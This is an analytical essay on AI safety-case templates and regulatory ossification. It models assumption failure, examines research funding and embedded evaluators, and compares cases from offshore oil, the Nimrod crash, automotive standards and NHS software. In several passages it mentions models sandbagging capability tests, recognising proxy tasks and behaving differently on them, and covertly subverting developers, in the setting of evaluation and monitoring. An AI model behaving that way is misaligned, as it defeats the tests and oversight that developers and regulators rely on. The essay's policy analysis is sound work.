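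The chance that every assumption still holds t months after a revision is then e<sup>−t/L</sup>. Averaging this over the whole cycle gives the share of time for which the template is sound, (L/T)(1 − e<sup>−T/L</sup>). For the rest of the time, at least one assumption has failed:

share of time with a failed assumption = 1 − (L/T)(1 − e<sup>−T/L</sup>)

If it takes 12 months on average for one of a template's assumptions to fail, a template revised every five years has a failed assumption about 80 per cent of the time. Revising it every year reduces this to 37 per cent, and every six months to 21 per cent. Yearly revision is not enough because some failures occur in the first month and remain for the other eleven.

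Adding assumptions shortens L. If a template has n independent assumptions that each last M months on average, the first one fails after M/n months on average. The table uses an assumed M of 60 months (five years).

| Number of assumptions | L, in months | Revised every 5 years | Revised every year | Revised every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 37% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 30 | 57% | 18% | 9% |
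| 5 | 12 | 80% | 37% | 21% |
| 10 | 6 | 90% | 57% | 37% |

In practice, a template's assumptions last for different lengths of time, and the shortest-lived ones reduce L the most. For example, a template might have three assumptions with average lives of 20 years (its list of dangers), 5 years (its risk models) and 1 year (its pass mark). Adding the three failure rates gives an L of 9.6 months. Without the pass mark, L rises to 48 months.

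On a five-year cycle, leaving out the pass mark cuts the share of time that the template contains a failed assumption from 84 per cent to 43 per cent. Keeping the pass mark and revising the whole template every year would also give 43 per cent, because the formula depends only on the ratio of T to L. A legislature that can't revise quickly could do as well as one that revises every year by writing less of the template into law, provided somebody else can still set a sensible pass mark.

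The model underestimates how often slow institutions' templates are out of date, because it assumes that each revision is current on the day it takes effect. If officials settle the text D months earlier, the chance that it is still sound on its first day is e<sup>−D/L</sup>. With L at 12 months, a template fixed on the day the SAFE AI Act passed would have a 22 per cent chance of being intact 18 months later. If the text of each yearly revision were settled a year before it took effect, the template would contain a failed assumption 77 per cent of the time, instead of 37 per cent. Meeting more often would barely help such a committee unless it also shortened that delay.

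In other ways the model overstates the problem. One new AI model may break several assumptions at once, as the elastic cord broke both the test and the pass mark for the garden swing, so failures may come less often than the table implies. A regulator might also notice a failure and act before the next scheduled revision. And some failures can be foreseen, particularly that of an inability argument, which becomes more likely as AI models improve rather than occurring at a constant rate.

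The formula also gives every failed assumption the same weight. A pass mark that has become too strict, which may keep a useful model off the market, counts the same as a test that a model has learned to recognise, which may let a dangerous model through. The formula does not account for revisions that make the template worse, either.

L is the biggest unknown, because the 12-month figure is a guess. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level 22 months after the cyber inability template appeared, and the template's central claim had probably become false for the company's best models before then. One case is not enough to estimate an average.

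## How research and funding gather around required components

Officials who revise a safety-case template can only add methods that somebody has already developed. The old template influences which methods get developed, because a rule that lists acceptable evidence also creates customers for that evidence.

In the garden example, the council requires a sandbag test, so every family with a swing needs one. A firm starts selling tests, and two competitors follow. The local university wins a grant to study how sandbags wear out, and its graduates go to work for the testing firms. The inventor of the strain sensor never finds a customer and moves to other work. Ten years later, the council reviews the requirement and asks for expert advice. The advice is honest and much of it is useful, but almost all the town's experts on swing safety now specialise in sandbags.

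An AI safety-case template could become entrenched in five steps. A rule names the accepted evidence, developers pay for that evidence, funders and assessors specialise in it, more people train in it, and those people advise on the next version of the template. This process would add to the increasing returns from keeping the template, the same effect that kept typists on QWERTY, even if everyone acted in good faith.

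Nobody has yet made a safety-case template compulsory for frontier AI, so today's grants can't show how a compulsory template affects research, but they can show whether research and funding have started to gather around particular components without one.

### Two projects and one slot

Suppose a researcher has one year and two ideas. The first would improve a kind of proxy task that the template requires, and has an 80 per cent chance of producing 1 unit of safety progress. The second is a new method that fits nowhere in the template, and has a 50 per cent chance of producing 2 units. The new method is the better choice because its expected progress is 1.0 units, compared with 0.8 for the first idea.

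Now suppose the new method's result counts only if officials revise the template in time to accept it, and there is a 25 per cent chance that they will. The second project's value falls to 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25, less than a third of the first project's value. The researcher would have to put the chance of a timely revision at 80 per cent or more for the second project to be worth as much as the first.

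The rule has not changed how well either method works. A developer could still use the new method privately and catch a real danger with it, so 0.25 is only its value as evidence for a regulator. Its value to the public is between 0.25 and 1.0.

A funder with money for two teams should choose differently from a researcher with one year. Suppose the teams succeed or fail independently, and a second success with the same method adds nothing. The first team on proxy tasks is worth 0.8. A second adds value only if the first fails, which has a probability of 0.2, so it adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A team on the new method adds 0.25 even after the discount, so the funder should back one team on each. But if the teams choose for themselves, and each gets credit only for its own result, both will work on proxy tasks. Crowding is therefore more likely when researchers each choose for their own credit than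 when someone considers the whole portfolio.

The 25 per cent can also change, because officials are more likely to make room for a method that has published results. If researchers avoid the method because they expect no revision, they make revision less likely.

### What the funders ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did a lot to turn safety cases into a research subject, and made them a separate research agenda in 2024, as Feakins and colleagues recount. Safety cases appealed partly because drafting one shows researchers what they don't know. Buhl and colleagues list technical questions that came up repeatedly as the institute sketched cases: how far developers can rely on capability tests, whether evaluators are getting a model's best performance, and whether future models might sandbag. The inability template makes assumptions about all three. The template was therefore already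 drawing attention to particular questions, and these were the right ones because the assumptions were likely to fail.

The institute's grants follow the templates much less closely. The first round of its largest programme, the Alignment Project, totals over £27 million for more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The money comes from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

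UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says the project aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. These goals look like control and trustworthiness arguments. But a funder who had never seen a safety case would probably have chosen the same goals, so the resemblance is poor evidence that templates influenced the funding. The questions under these goals follow academic disciplines, and applicants may propose unlisted work.

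The smaller British programmes are also broad. The AISI Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and closed on 1 August 2025, according to its notice on Contracts Finder (2025). Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, includes "protocols and safety cases" among the suitable topics for the Systemic Safety Grants, in a long list that also covers misinformation and effects on jobs.

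Outside government, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on a 2025 call for technical safety research in 21 areas. One of them, control evaluations, produces the evidence that a control argument needs. However, Redwood Research published that method in December 2023, before Clymer and colleagues made control one of their four categories.

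| Programme | Money | Timing | Link to safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million; grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Launched 2025; first grants announced February 2026 | Neither goal names a template component |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Closed August 2025 | Priority areas overlap with control arguments |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase | First phase opened 2024 | Mentions safety cases as one topic of many |
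| Open Philanthropy's technical call | About $40 million | 2025 | One area of 21 supplies evidence for control arguments |

None of these programmes makes funding conditional on completing a template. Most of the projects would make sense even if safety cases didn't exist, so the sum of the amounts in the table is not a measure of "safety-case funding".

Ordinary grant rules can favour predictable work even without a template. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes monthly payments in arrears that depend on reports against milestones. This suits a project with an 80 per cent chance of success better than one with a 50 per cent chance, because it is hard to write milestones for an idea that may not work. A compulsory template would add to the pressure to choose predictable work.

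The Alignment Project is closed to applications, and future calls may look different. According to its front page, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but its research areas page still lists summer 2026 as the expected reopening date.

### Assessors move inside the companies

Outside assessors check a developer's models or its claims about them, and their work has grown quickly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one risk assessment by the organisation in 2023, three in 2024 and nine in 2025. Legal requirements are beginning to add to demand for this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

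Until recently, most assessors tested models from the outside. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. Apollo Research is to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce is to review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire is to analyse the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

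MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

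Safety cases already influence what these assessors examine. In September, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outsiders to review, and the first is its safety cases (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors are to check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the case. Transluce's access includes safety-case documentation.

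Apollo Research shows how quickly an argument structure can become a work plan. On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed organising assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make in order to continue safely:

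- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer;
- strong tests find no inclination towards subversion;
- the model never attempted subversion during internal use;
- people would detect any reasoning about subversion.

Less than seven weeks later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating the same four questions.

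Apollo raised these questions voluntarily, and they are good ones. But the fourth claim relies on models' reasoning being readable, and former OpenAI staff say reasoning is already harder to monitor in Astra-class models. If a regulator adopted the four claims as a template next year, assessors with experience of them would be in demand even if the fourth claim had become impossible to support.

Trained people are also gathering around the required components. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer might argue that its model won't cause a catastrophe by scheming. Its co-authors came from Apollo, METR, Redwood Research and the UK institute, among others. Two years later, Apollo and METR are both inside OpenAI as assessors. This is roughly what one would hope for in a small field, since the people who understand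 an argument best should be checking it. But a flaw they all overlooked in 2024 has a good chance of being missed again.

### When access takes the place of money

The market for these assessors is odd because some of them refuse payment and need access from developers instead. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

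A developer can influence research without paying for it, by deciding what access to grant. Under the pilot's terms, Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which limits OpenAI's power but doesn't remove it. If developers gave access only to what a template required, assessors would become expert in the required parts simply because those were the parts they could study.

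In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) worries that the hope of another invitation will soften an assessor's findings. He criticizes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors. The AEF-1 form has a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but none about jobs they have just left or may be about to take. In one assessment of Anthropic, the form correctly recorded "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

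These examples show opportunities for bias, but not that any assessor changed a finding. The movement of staff matters to how templates develop even if everyone is scrupulous. Someone who spends three years preparing proxy tasks at a developer and then joins an assessor will probably regard proxy tasks as normal evidence.

The assessors have proposed some safeguards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with over 100 signatories, asks companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. It also opposes letting AI companies own evaluators or make payment depend on the findings. OpenAI's terms for the pilot include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Of these measures, publishing disagreements would probably do the most to keep a template from becoming fixed,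 because it would warn officials early that part of an argument had become doubtful.

Assessors and developers already advise rule-makers. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST, and works with the UK institute. OpenAI hopes the lessons in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) will inform emerging standards, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with the American and British institutes as a foundation for practices that others can standardise. An office writing its first standard should consult these organisations, but it would be a problem if it still had nobody else to consult by the third edition.

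### An aviation rule and the research that followed it

Aviation has a much longer record of research following a required measure. DO-178B, the 1992 standard for aircraft software, calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of the most critical software. Tests must show, among other things, that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Suppose a warning sounds if an aircraft is low and either its wheels are up or its flaps are in the wrong position. The three conditions can each be true or false, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

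| Low? | Wheels up? | Flaps wrong? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in height, so they show that height matters. The first and third rows show the same for the wheels, and the last two for the flaps. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup>. With 20 conditions, that is at least 21 tests instead of more than a million.

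The MC/DC requirement gave researchers a well-defined problem and customers for their work. They worked out which variants of the measure were equivalent, how to generate the tests automatically, and whether the tests found real mistakes. Some results were encouraging. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied MC/DC to the attitude control software of the HETE-2 scientific satellite. The extra tests found important errors that functional testing had missed, although the work took about 40 per cent of the total testing time.

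Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008) wrote each of six realistic avionics systems in two ways, one with its logic spread over many simple expressions and one with those expressions combined. Tests that achieved the required coverage on the simple version achieved 29.5 per cent less on average on the combined version. A developer could therefore make the coverage target easier to reach by rearranging the code, without improving the tests.

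Whalen and colleagues (2013) noticed that a test can run faulty code without the fault affecting anything the tester checks. They changed the coverage measure to require that the effect be observable, and tests that met the new measure found up to 88 per cent more faults. Gay and colleagues (2015) found that tests generated only to achieve coverage sometimes did no better than the same number of random tests. Coverage was more useful as a check on tests that engineers had chosen for other reasons.

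The best critics of the MC/DC requirement were therefore researchers it had drawn to the subject. Researchers who specialise in a required method may be the first to find its flaws, which is one reason to concentrate them on it. The standard has been slower to benefit from their work. DO-178C kept MC/DC in 2011, two years before the improved measure appeared.

MC/DC may have drawn effort away from better alternatives, but this is harder to establish. The obvious candidate is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. DO-178B allowed it as an alternative method, but detailed guidance on how to get credit for it came only with DO-178C. Airbus nevertheless used proofs in place of some unit tests on the A380 before then, so a large company evidently had the resources to argue for a method without that guidance. Smaller companies may have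 been put off, but formal verification was also expensive and required rare skills, so it might have stayed uncommon under any standard.

### Evidence that has nowhere to go

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety-case researchers have underused evidence from a model's development and from the organisation developing it. They compare a model with an aircraft engine. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are one step among many. In much of the AI literature, researchers instead argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong with it.

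The neglected evidence includes changes to a model's training data that limit what it learns about biological or nuclear weapons. It also includes records of managers weighing whether to adopt a new design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to read. Engineers in other industries keep hazard logs, which track each known danger and who is dealing with it. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers already produce much of the raw material for such a log.

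Under the cyber inability template, a developer that removes material on cyberattacks before training gets credit for this work only if it lowers the model's test scores. That is partly fair, because a filter that doesn't reduce the ability has failed. But a record of the filtering would also support the template's weakest assumption, that a low score reflects a real lack of ability, because sandbagging is a less likely explanation if the model never saw the material. The template has no place for this evidence, so developers have less reason to collect it and funders have less reason to pay for research on how well filtering works.

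Organisational evidence is in an even weaker position. Hilton and colleagues, in a paper on open problems, imply that arguments from an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect that such arguments matter more for capable systems, because a powerful model that nobody fully understands needs a careful organisation around it more than a weak model does. Feakins and colleagues come from the assurance profession, whose skills would be worth more if they were right, but OpenAI's recent dismissals of safety staff make the question hard to ignore.

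The gap is partly closing, as OpenAI's September guidelines cover safeguards and operations during training, and Apollo's first question is about what training rewards. Organisations receive less attention. None of Apollo's four claims concerns whether employees feel free to object, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends monitoring, security controls and model alignment as the three priority areas.

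Most of the early work came from machine learning researchers and AI evaluators, who wrote about the evidence they knew how to produce. This neglect therefore came from their backgrounds, not from a compulsory template. A rule that codified their templates would give everyone else a financial reason to preserve the gap.

### Telling distortion from sensible focus

The best argument for letting required components guide research is that research has to be prioritised somehow. There are few experienced assessors, frontier models appear every few weeks, and a test can be scientifically interesting without helping anyone decide whether to release a model. With a shared structure, researchers can see which missing results would change a decision, and they can divide the work. OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise, which would be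 difficult if each understood the argument differently.

With different numbers, the worked example would support this reply. If the template's slots were well chosen, the project with a slot might be the one whose result is worth 2. Following the template would then be the right choice even if no rule required it.

Research does not always need a place in a safety-case template to attract money. The cyber inability template has no place for evidence from a model's internal workings, which is Goodfire's speciality. Yet Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that a method can prosper without a regulator requiring it if developers find it useful for building their products. Evidence about whether employees are afraid to object lacks that commercial use, so it depends much more on what the rules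 require.

A rise in spending on a required component after a rule takes effect would not show whether the rule is distorting research. Suppose proxy tasks receive 20 per cent of safety research grants before a template becomes compulsory and 40 per cent afterwards. The same increase could occur whether the template was distorting research or had correctly identified a neglected problem.

The failure of a required component can reveal whether the rule is sustaining research on it. Suppose good studies show that models recognise most proxy tasks and behave differently on them. If researchers chose their work according to the danger, the share of grants for routine proxy tasks should fall from 40 per cent, perhaps to 10 per cent within two years, while work on better tests grows. But the share could stay at 40 per cent because developers still have to submit the results. A comparison with countries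 that have no such rule would help to separate the rule's effect from research fashion.

Funders could also publish anonymised subjects and scores for the applications they reject. If panels regularly rated proposals that addressed no required component as better science than those that did, then rejected them because no regulator would use the results, that would be direct evidence of distortion. A list of successful grants can't show this, or the ideas that researchers never bothered to submit.

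Incident reports can help show whether the components a template requires address the actual dangers. For each serious incident, investigators could record whether the required evidence would have warned of it and whether another available method would have done so. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, would count against a template that applied only to releases. Funders would learn more about where the next grant should go from a dozen such records than from the size of the current research literature.

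These comparisons all need figures from before a rule takes effect. The Alignment Project's first 60 or so grants and the assessors' published work would be a reasonable starting point, but someone would have to classify them, while the templates are still voluntary, by the kind of evidence they produce.

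## What happened when other industries codified safety arguments

Oil companies, aircraft makers, carmakers and suppliers of hospital software have had to justify the safety of their products under rules they don't control. Some of those rules ossified. Others were sound but people followed them badly, which can look much like ossification from outside.

Form-filling and a frozen list of methods both produce useless paperwork, but only the frozen list is ossification. Suppose the council lets each family argue in its own words that its garden swing is safe. A family could still copy the neighbours' answer without looking at its own rope. This is form-filling, and rewriting the rule would not cure it, because the rule already allows a good answer. If the council instead lists sandbag tests as the accepted method and keeps the list unchanged after elastic cord comes into use, the list is frozen.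 If the council notices the cord and changes the test in time, it has adapted.

### Offshore oil before and after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, Occidental's oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), offshore safety at the time was based on a rigid set of regulations that applied equally to every installation and that inspectors enforced.

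Those regulations came from an Act of 1971. In 1974 Parliament adopted a goal-based law for workplaces on land, and in 1977 it formally extended that law offshore, but the Department of Energy kept to its narrow rules. The Independent reports that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the disaster, concluded that the department's approach had held back offshore safety by "many years".

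The offshore rules had ossified, because the department didn't use a better approach that was already law. But the rules specified equipment and procedures and didn't require anyone to write a safety argument.

According to the energy secretary's summary to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Cullen found that the underlying causes of the Piper Alpha disaster were communication failures and weak management control. Inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to a successful prosecution, but the system put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety. An inspector working from a list of required equipment could find faults every year without checking whether the day shift told the night shift what it had taken apart.

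Understaffing is a rival explanation. In the same debate, the opposition's spokesman said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Even better rules might have failed with so few inspectors to apply them.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should submit a safety case covering its safety management, its control of major hazards, and the refuge and escape routes on the installation. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Most regulations would set goals, although Cullen expected some detailed ones would still be necessary. Mansfield (1992) wrote that the intention was for safety measures to keep improving with technical innovation.

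The new regulations followed in 1992, and by November 1995 HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation in British waters, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The risk finding came from figures in a limited number of the companies' own safety cases, so it is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be. The effect of the regulations is also hard to separate from the effect of the Piper Alpha disaster. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence.

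Managers mostly supported the new system but found it bureaucratic. One company had to write separate safety cases for installations with the same design. Their most common worry was a drift back towards prescription, because HSE was adding regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response, with an approved code of practice, underneath the safety-case rules. Goal-based law can apparently accumulate prescriptive detail within three years.

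Other critics thought the rules were too loose. Charles Woolfson, an academic who studied the industry, argued that oil companies dismissed any specific target as old-fashioned and used the language of goal-setting to keep wide discretion.

The government replaced the regulations in 2005, partly so that operators would not have to resubmit each case every three years, and replaced them again in 2015. The safety-case regime has therefore adapted, but the paperwork is heavy, and a single offshore safety case can run to more than 800 pages.

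The United States kept a prescriptive system offshore. Paterson notes in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, people called for replacing it with something closer to the British system. In both countries, then, people had known of an alternative for years, but it became a priority only after a disaster.

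### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most probably during the refuelling, and a hot-air duct ignited it.

Military regulations had required a safety case for such aircraft since September 2002, and XV230's fleet had one. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who wrote the review, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

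The executive summary, which is available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how three organisations missed it:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fatal one, hazard H73, was both. BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.
- The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed H73 as tolerable.
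- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

All this rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so there was no new hazard that the safety case could not describe. Hazard H73 had its own entry, but people hadn't done the work that the entry required.

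The Nimrod safety case was treated as a form-filling exercise even though the rule that governed it was flexible. A better template would have made little difference, because the adviser didn't read the reports, yet Nimrod is sometimes used as a warning about safety-case templates in general.

The nearest thing to an outdated assumption concerned the aircraft's age. The air force was flying its Nimrods harder and kept postponing their retirement. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases for describing old aircraft as designed and ignoring how they had deteriorated. But those assumptions were in the individual safety cases, so the people who wrote them could have changed them without a change in regulation.

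Flexible rules did not produce varied documents, either. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen common shortcomings of military safety cases. One is that they tended to follow the same mechanical format, to the point that secretaries at consultancies had written some of them. Nobody had made that format compulsory. Another is that auditors checked the process rather than the substance. A former inspector of railways had made a similar complaint to Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors of railway safety cases followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

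The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), and set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. But form-filling persisted. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that too many safety cases were still collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. The manual includes a diagram of an example argument with the words "not intended as a template" in the caption, evidently to discourage readers from copying it.

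### ISO 26262 and machine learning

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the main international standard for preventing harm from malfunctioning electronics in cars. It requires a safety case, but it also has tables of recommended methods, graded by how dangerous a failure would be. For example, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, meaning a second channel that can take over from the first, for software at the highest of its four levels. It makes no recommendation for or against such redundancy at the two lowest levels.

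Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that joins the units. They asked whether a developer could use each unit-level technique on a component that had learned its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's code.

About 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14, didn't apply at all. One is to avoid using the same variable name for several purposes, but a neural network has no variable names. Some others would work with changes. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues read the code to look for mistakes, which is hard when the "code" is millions of numbers. Some work as they are. A tester can break links in a neural network to see how it handles faults, as easily as they can corrupt a conventional program.

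This count favors the standard because it assumes that engineers use machine learning only inside separate units. Some researchers had already trained a single network to steer directly from camera images. Such a system has no units in the usual sense, so the unit-level techniques don't apply to it.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, traced the problem to the standard's assumptions that engineers can completely specify what a component should do and that people can read how it does it. Neither assumption holds for a network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers use examples because there is no complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki, who now counted 83 methods, estimated how much of the standard's checking survives when only one assumption fails, giving more weight to the methods that the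 standard recommends more strongly.

| Assumption that fails | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can specify the behaviour | 50% | 52% |
| People can read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Testing is hardly affected when nobody can interpret the network, because a tester only needs to see its inputs and outputs. However, about three-quarters of verification methods can no longer be used. A network that recognises pedestrians violates both assumptions, so its developer is worse off than either row suggests.

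The standard also covered only hazards caused by malfunctions. That excluded, for example, the danger to a driver who stops watching the road because the steering assistance works so well.

These assumptions were reasonable in 2011, because programmers wrote nearly all of a car's safety-critical software by hand. They stopped being true when carmakers adopted machine learning for perception, but the second edition, in December 2018, still had tables designed for conventional code. Those tables are a frozen list and fit the strict definition of ossification.

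The effects were milder than they might have been, because ISO 26262 is voluntary in most places and a company may use a method that isn't in the tables if it explains why the method meets the requirement. Carmakers kept selling cars with learned components, but when they most needed an agreed account of what a good explanation would contain, they didn't have one.

Salay and colleagues suggested rewriting the tables in terms of purpose. The rule about variable names is meant to help people understand the program, so the standard could call for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and leave developers to find one that suits a neural network. This wording would last much longer, but somebody would still have to decide which techniques count as accepted.

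The committees mostly added new documents instead. ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, including foreseeable misuse. Salay and Czarnecki pointed out during its development that it did not set requirements for how engineers develop the software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers training data, the development of AI components and the safety argument for them. It came 13 years after the first edition of ISO 26262 and seven years after the first count of the techniques that didn't fit.

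Adding documents rather than rewriting existing ones has the advantage of keeping the old tables, which are still useful for brakes and airbags. Programmers still write most of the software for those parts by hand, and replacing the tables to suit neural networks would have made it harder to check.

### UL 4600 and arguments that can expire

UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving vehicles, first published in 2020. Its drafters could learn from the trouble with ISO 26262. UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not specify a number of test miles, a pass mark, or which technology the developer must use.

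It mainly sets a long list of topics for the safety case to cover. A developer must address some topics whatever the design. It can leave out others if they don't apply to its vehicle or if it gives a good reason, and some are only suggestions. Within each topic, the developer chooses the argument. One company could argue that its vehicle detects pedestrians reliably because three kinds of sensor have to agree, and another could rely on a different design and different evidence.

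UL 4600 also calls for developers to measure whether their safety arguments still hold once the vehicles are on the road. Suppose a safety case depends on the claim that the vehicle brakes unnecessarily less than once every 10,000 miles. The developer tracks the rate across its fleet, and if the rate exceeds that limit, that part of the argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

New editions followed in 2022 and 2023. This looks like adaptation, but the standard is young and voluntary, and no change in technology has yet tested it as severely as machine learning tested ISO 26262. The standard was written to encourage thought, but because it covers several hundred topics, an assessor in a hurry could treat it as a checklist and return to form-filling.

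### A set report for hospital software

DCB0129, the National Health Service standard in England for manufacturers of health software, comes closer to a compulsory template, and AI products already have to meet it. The standard requires a plan for managing clinical risk, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, all supervised by a suitably qualified clinician. The accompanying guidance sets out the report's headings and a grid for scoring each hazard by likelihood and severity.

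NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which are AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, tells suppliers to comply with DCB0129. A company therefore already cannot properly supply this kind of AI product without a safety case in a set form. But the duty falls on the maker of the finished product, not the developer of the general-purpose model inside it, so it doesn't amount to a template for frontier AI.

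Suppose an AI scribe sometimes records an allergy that the patient doesn't have. The manufacturer enters this in the hazard log, lists the doctor's review of the notes as the control, and scores the likelihood. The log has room for all of this, but the score is unreliable because it depends on which version of the model is running and how carefully a doctor checks notes at the end of a long day. DCB0129 expects the manufacturer to revisit its safety case when the product changes, which is difficult if the supplier updates the model without notice.

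DCB0129 is therefore a fifth case of codification, but it has not ossified so far. It was written for conventional software, and its headings are general enough to fit an AI scribe. It would work less well for an AI system that acts by itself across a hospital, because the manufacturer could not list most of the hazards in advance.

### Which cases count as ossification

| Case | What the rule fixed | What changed | Outcome |
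|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore rules before Piper Alpha | Equipment and procedures | Goal-based law extended offshore in 1977 | Ossification |
| Offshore safety cases from 1992 | Topics, with some detailed rules underneath | Experience with the regime; new regulations in 2005 and 2015 | Adaptation, with some form-filling |
| Nimrod | A duty to produce a safety case | The aircraft aged and flew more | Form-filling |
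| ISO 26262 | Recommended software methods | Carmakers adopted machine learning | Ossification, eased by later standards |
| UL 4600 | A safety case and its topics | Driverless vehicles developed; two further editions | Adaptation so far |
| DCB0129 | Documents, headings and a scoring method | AI products arrived | Too early to tell |

Neither of the ossified texts was a safety-case template. The offshore regulations did not require a safety case, and the list of methods in ISO 26262 aged badly while its requirement for a safety case survived. On the scale from goal to pass mark, both texts fixed requirements near the pass-mark end, whereas the rules that adapted fixed little more than the topics to be covered.

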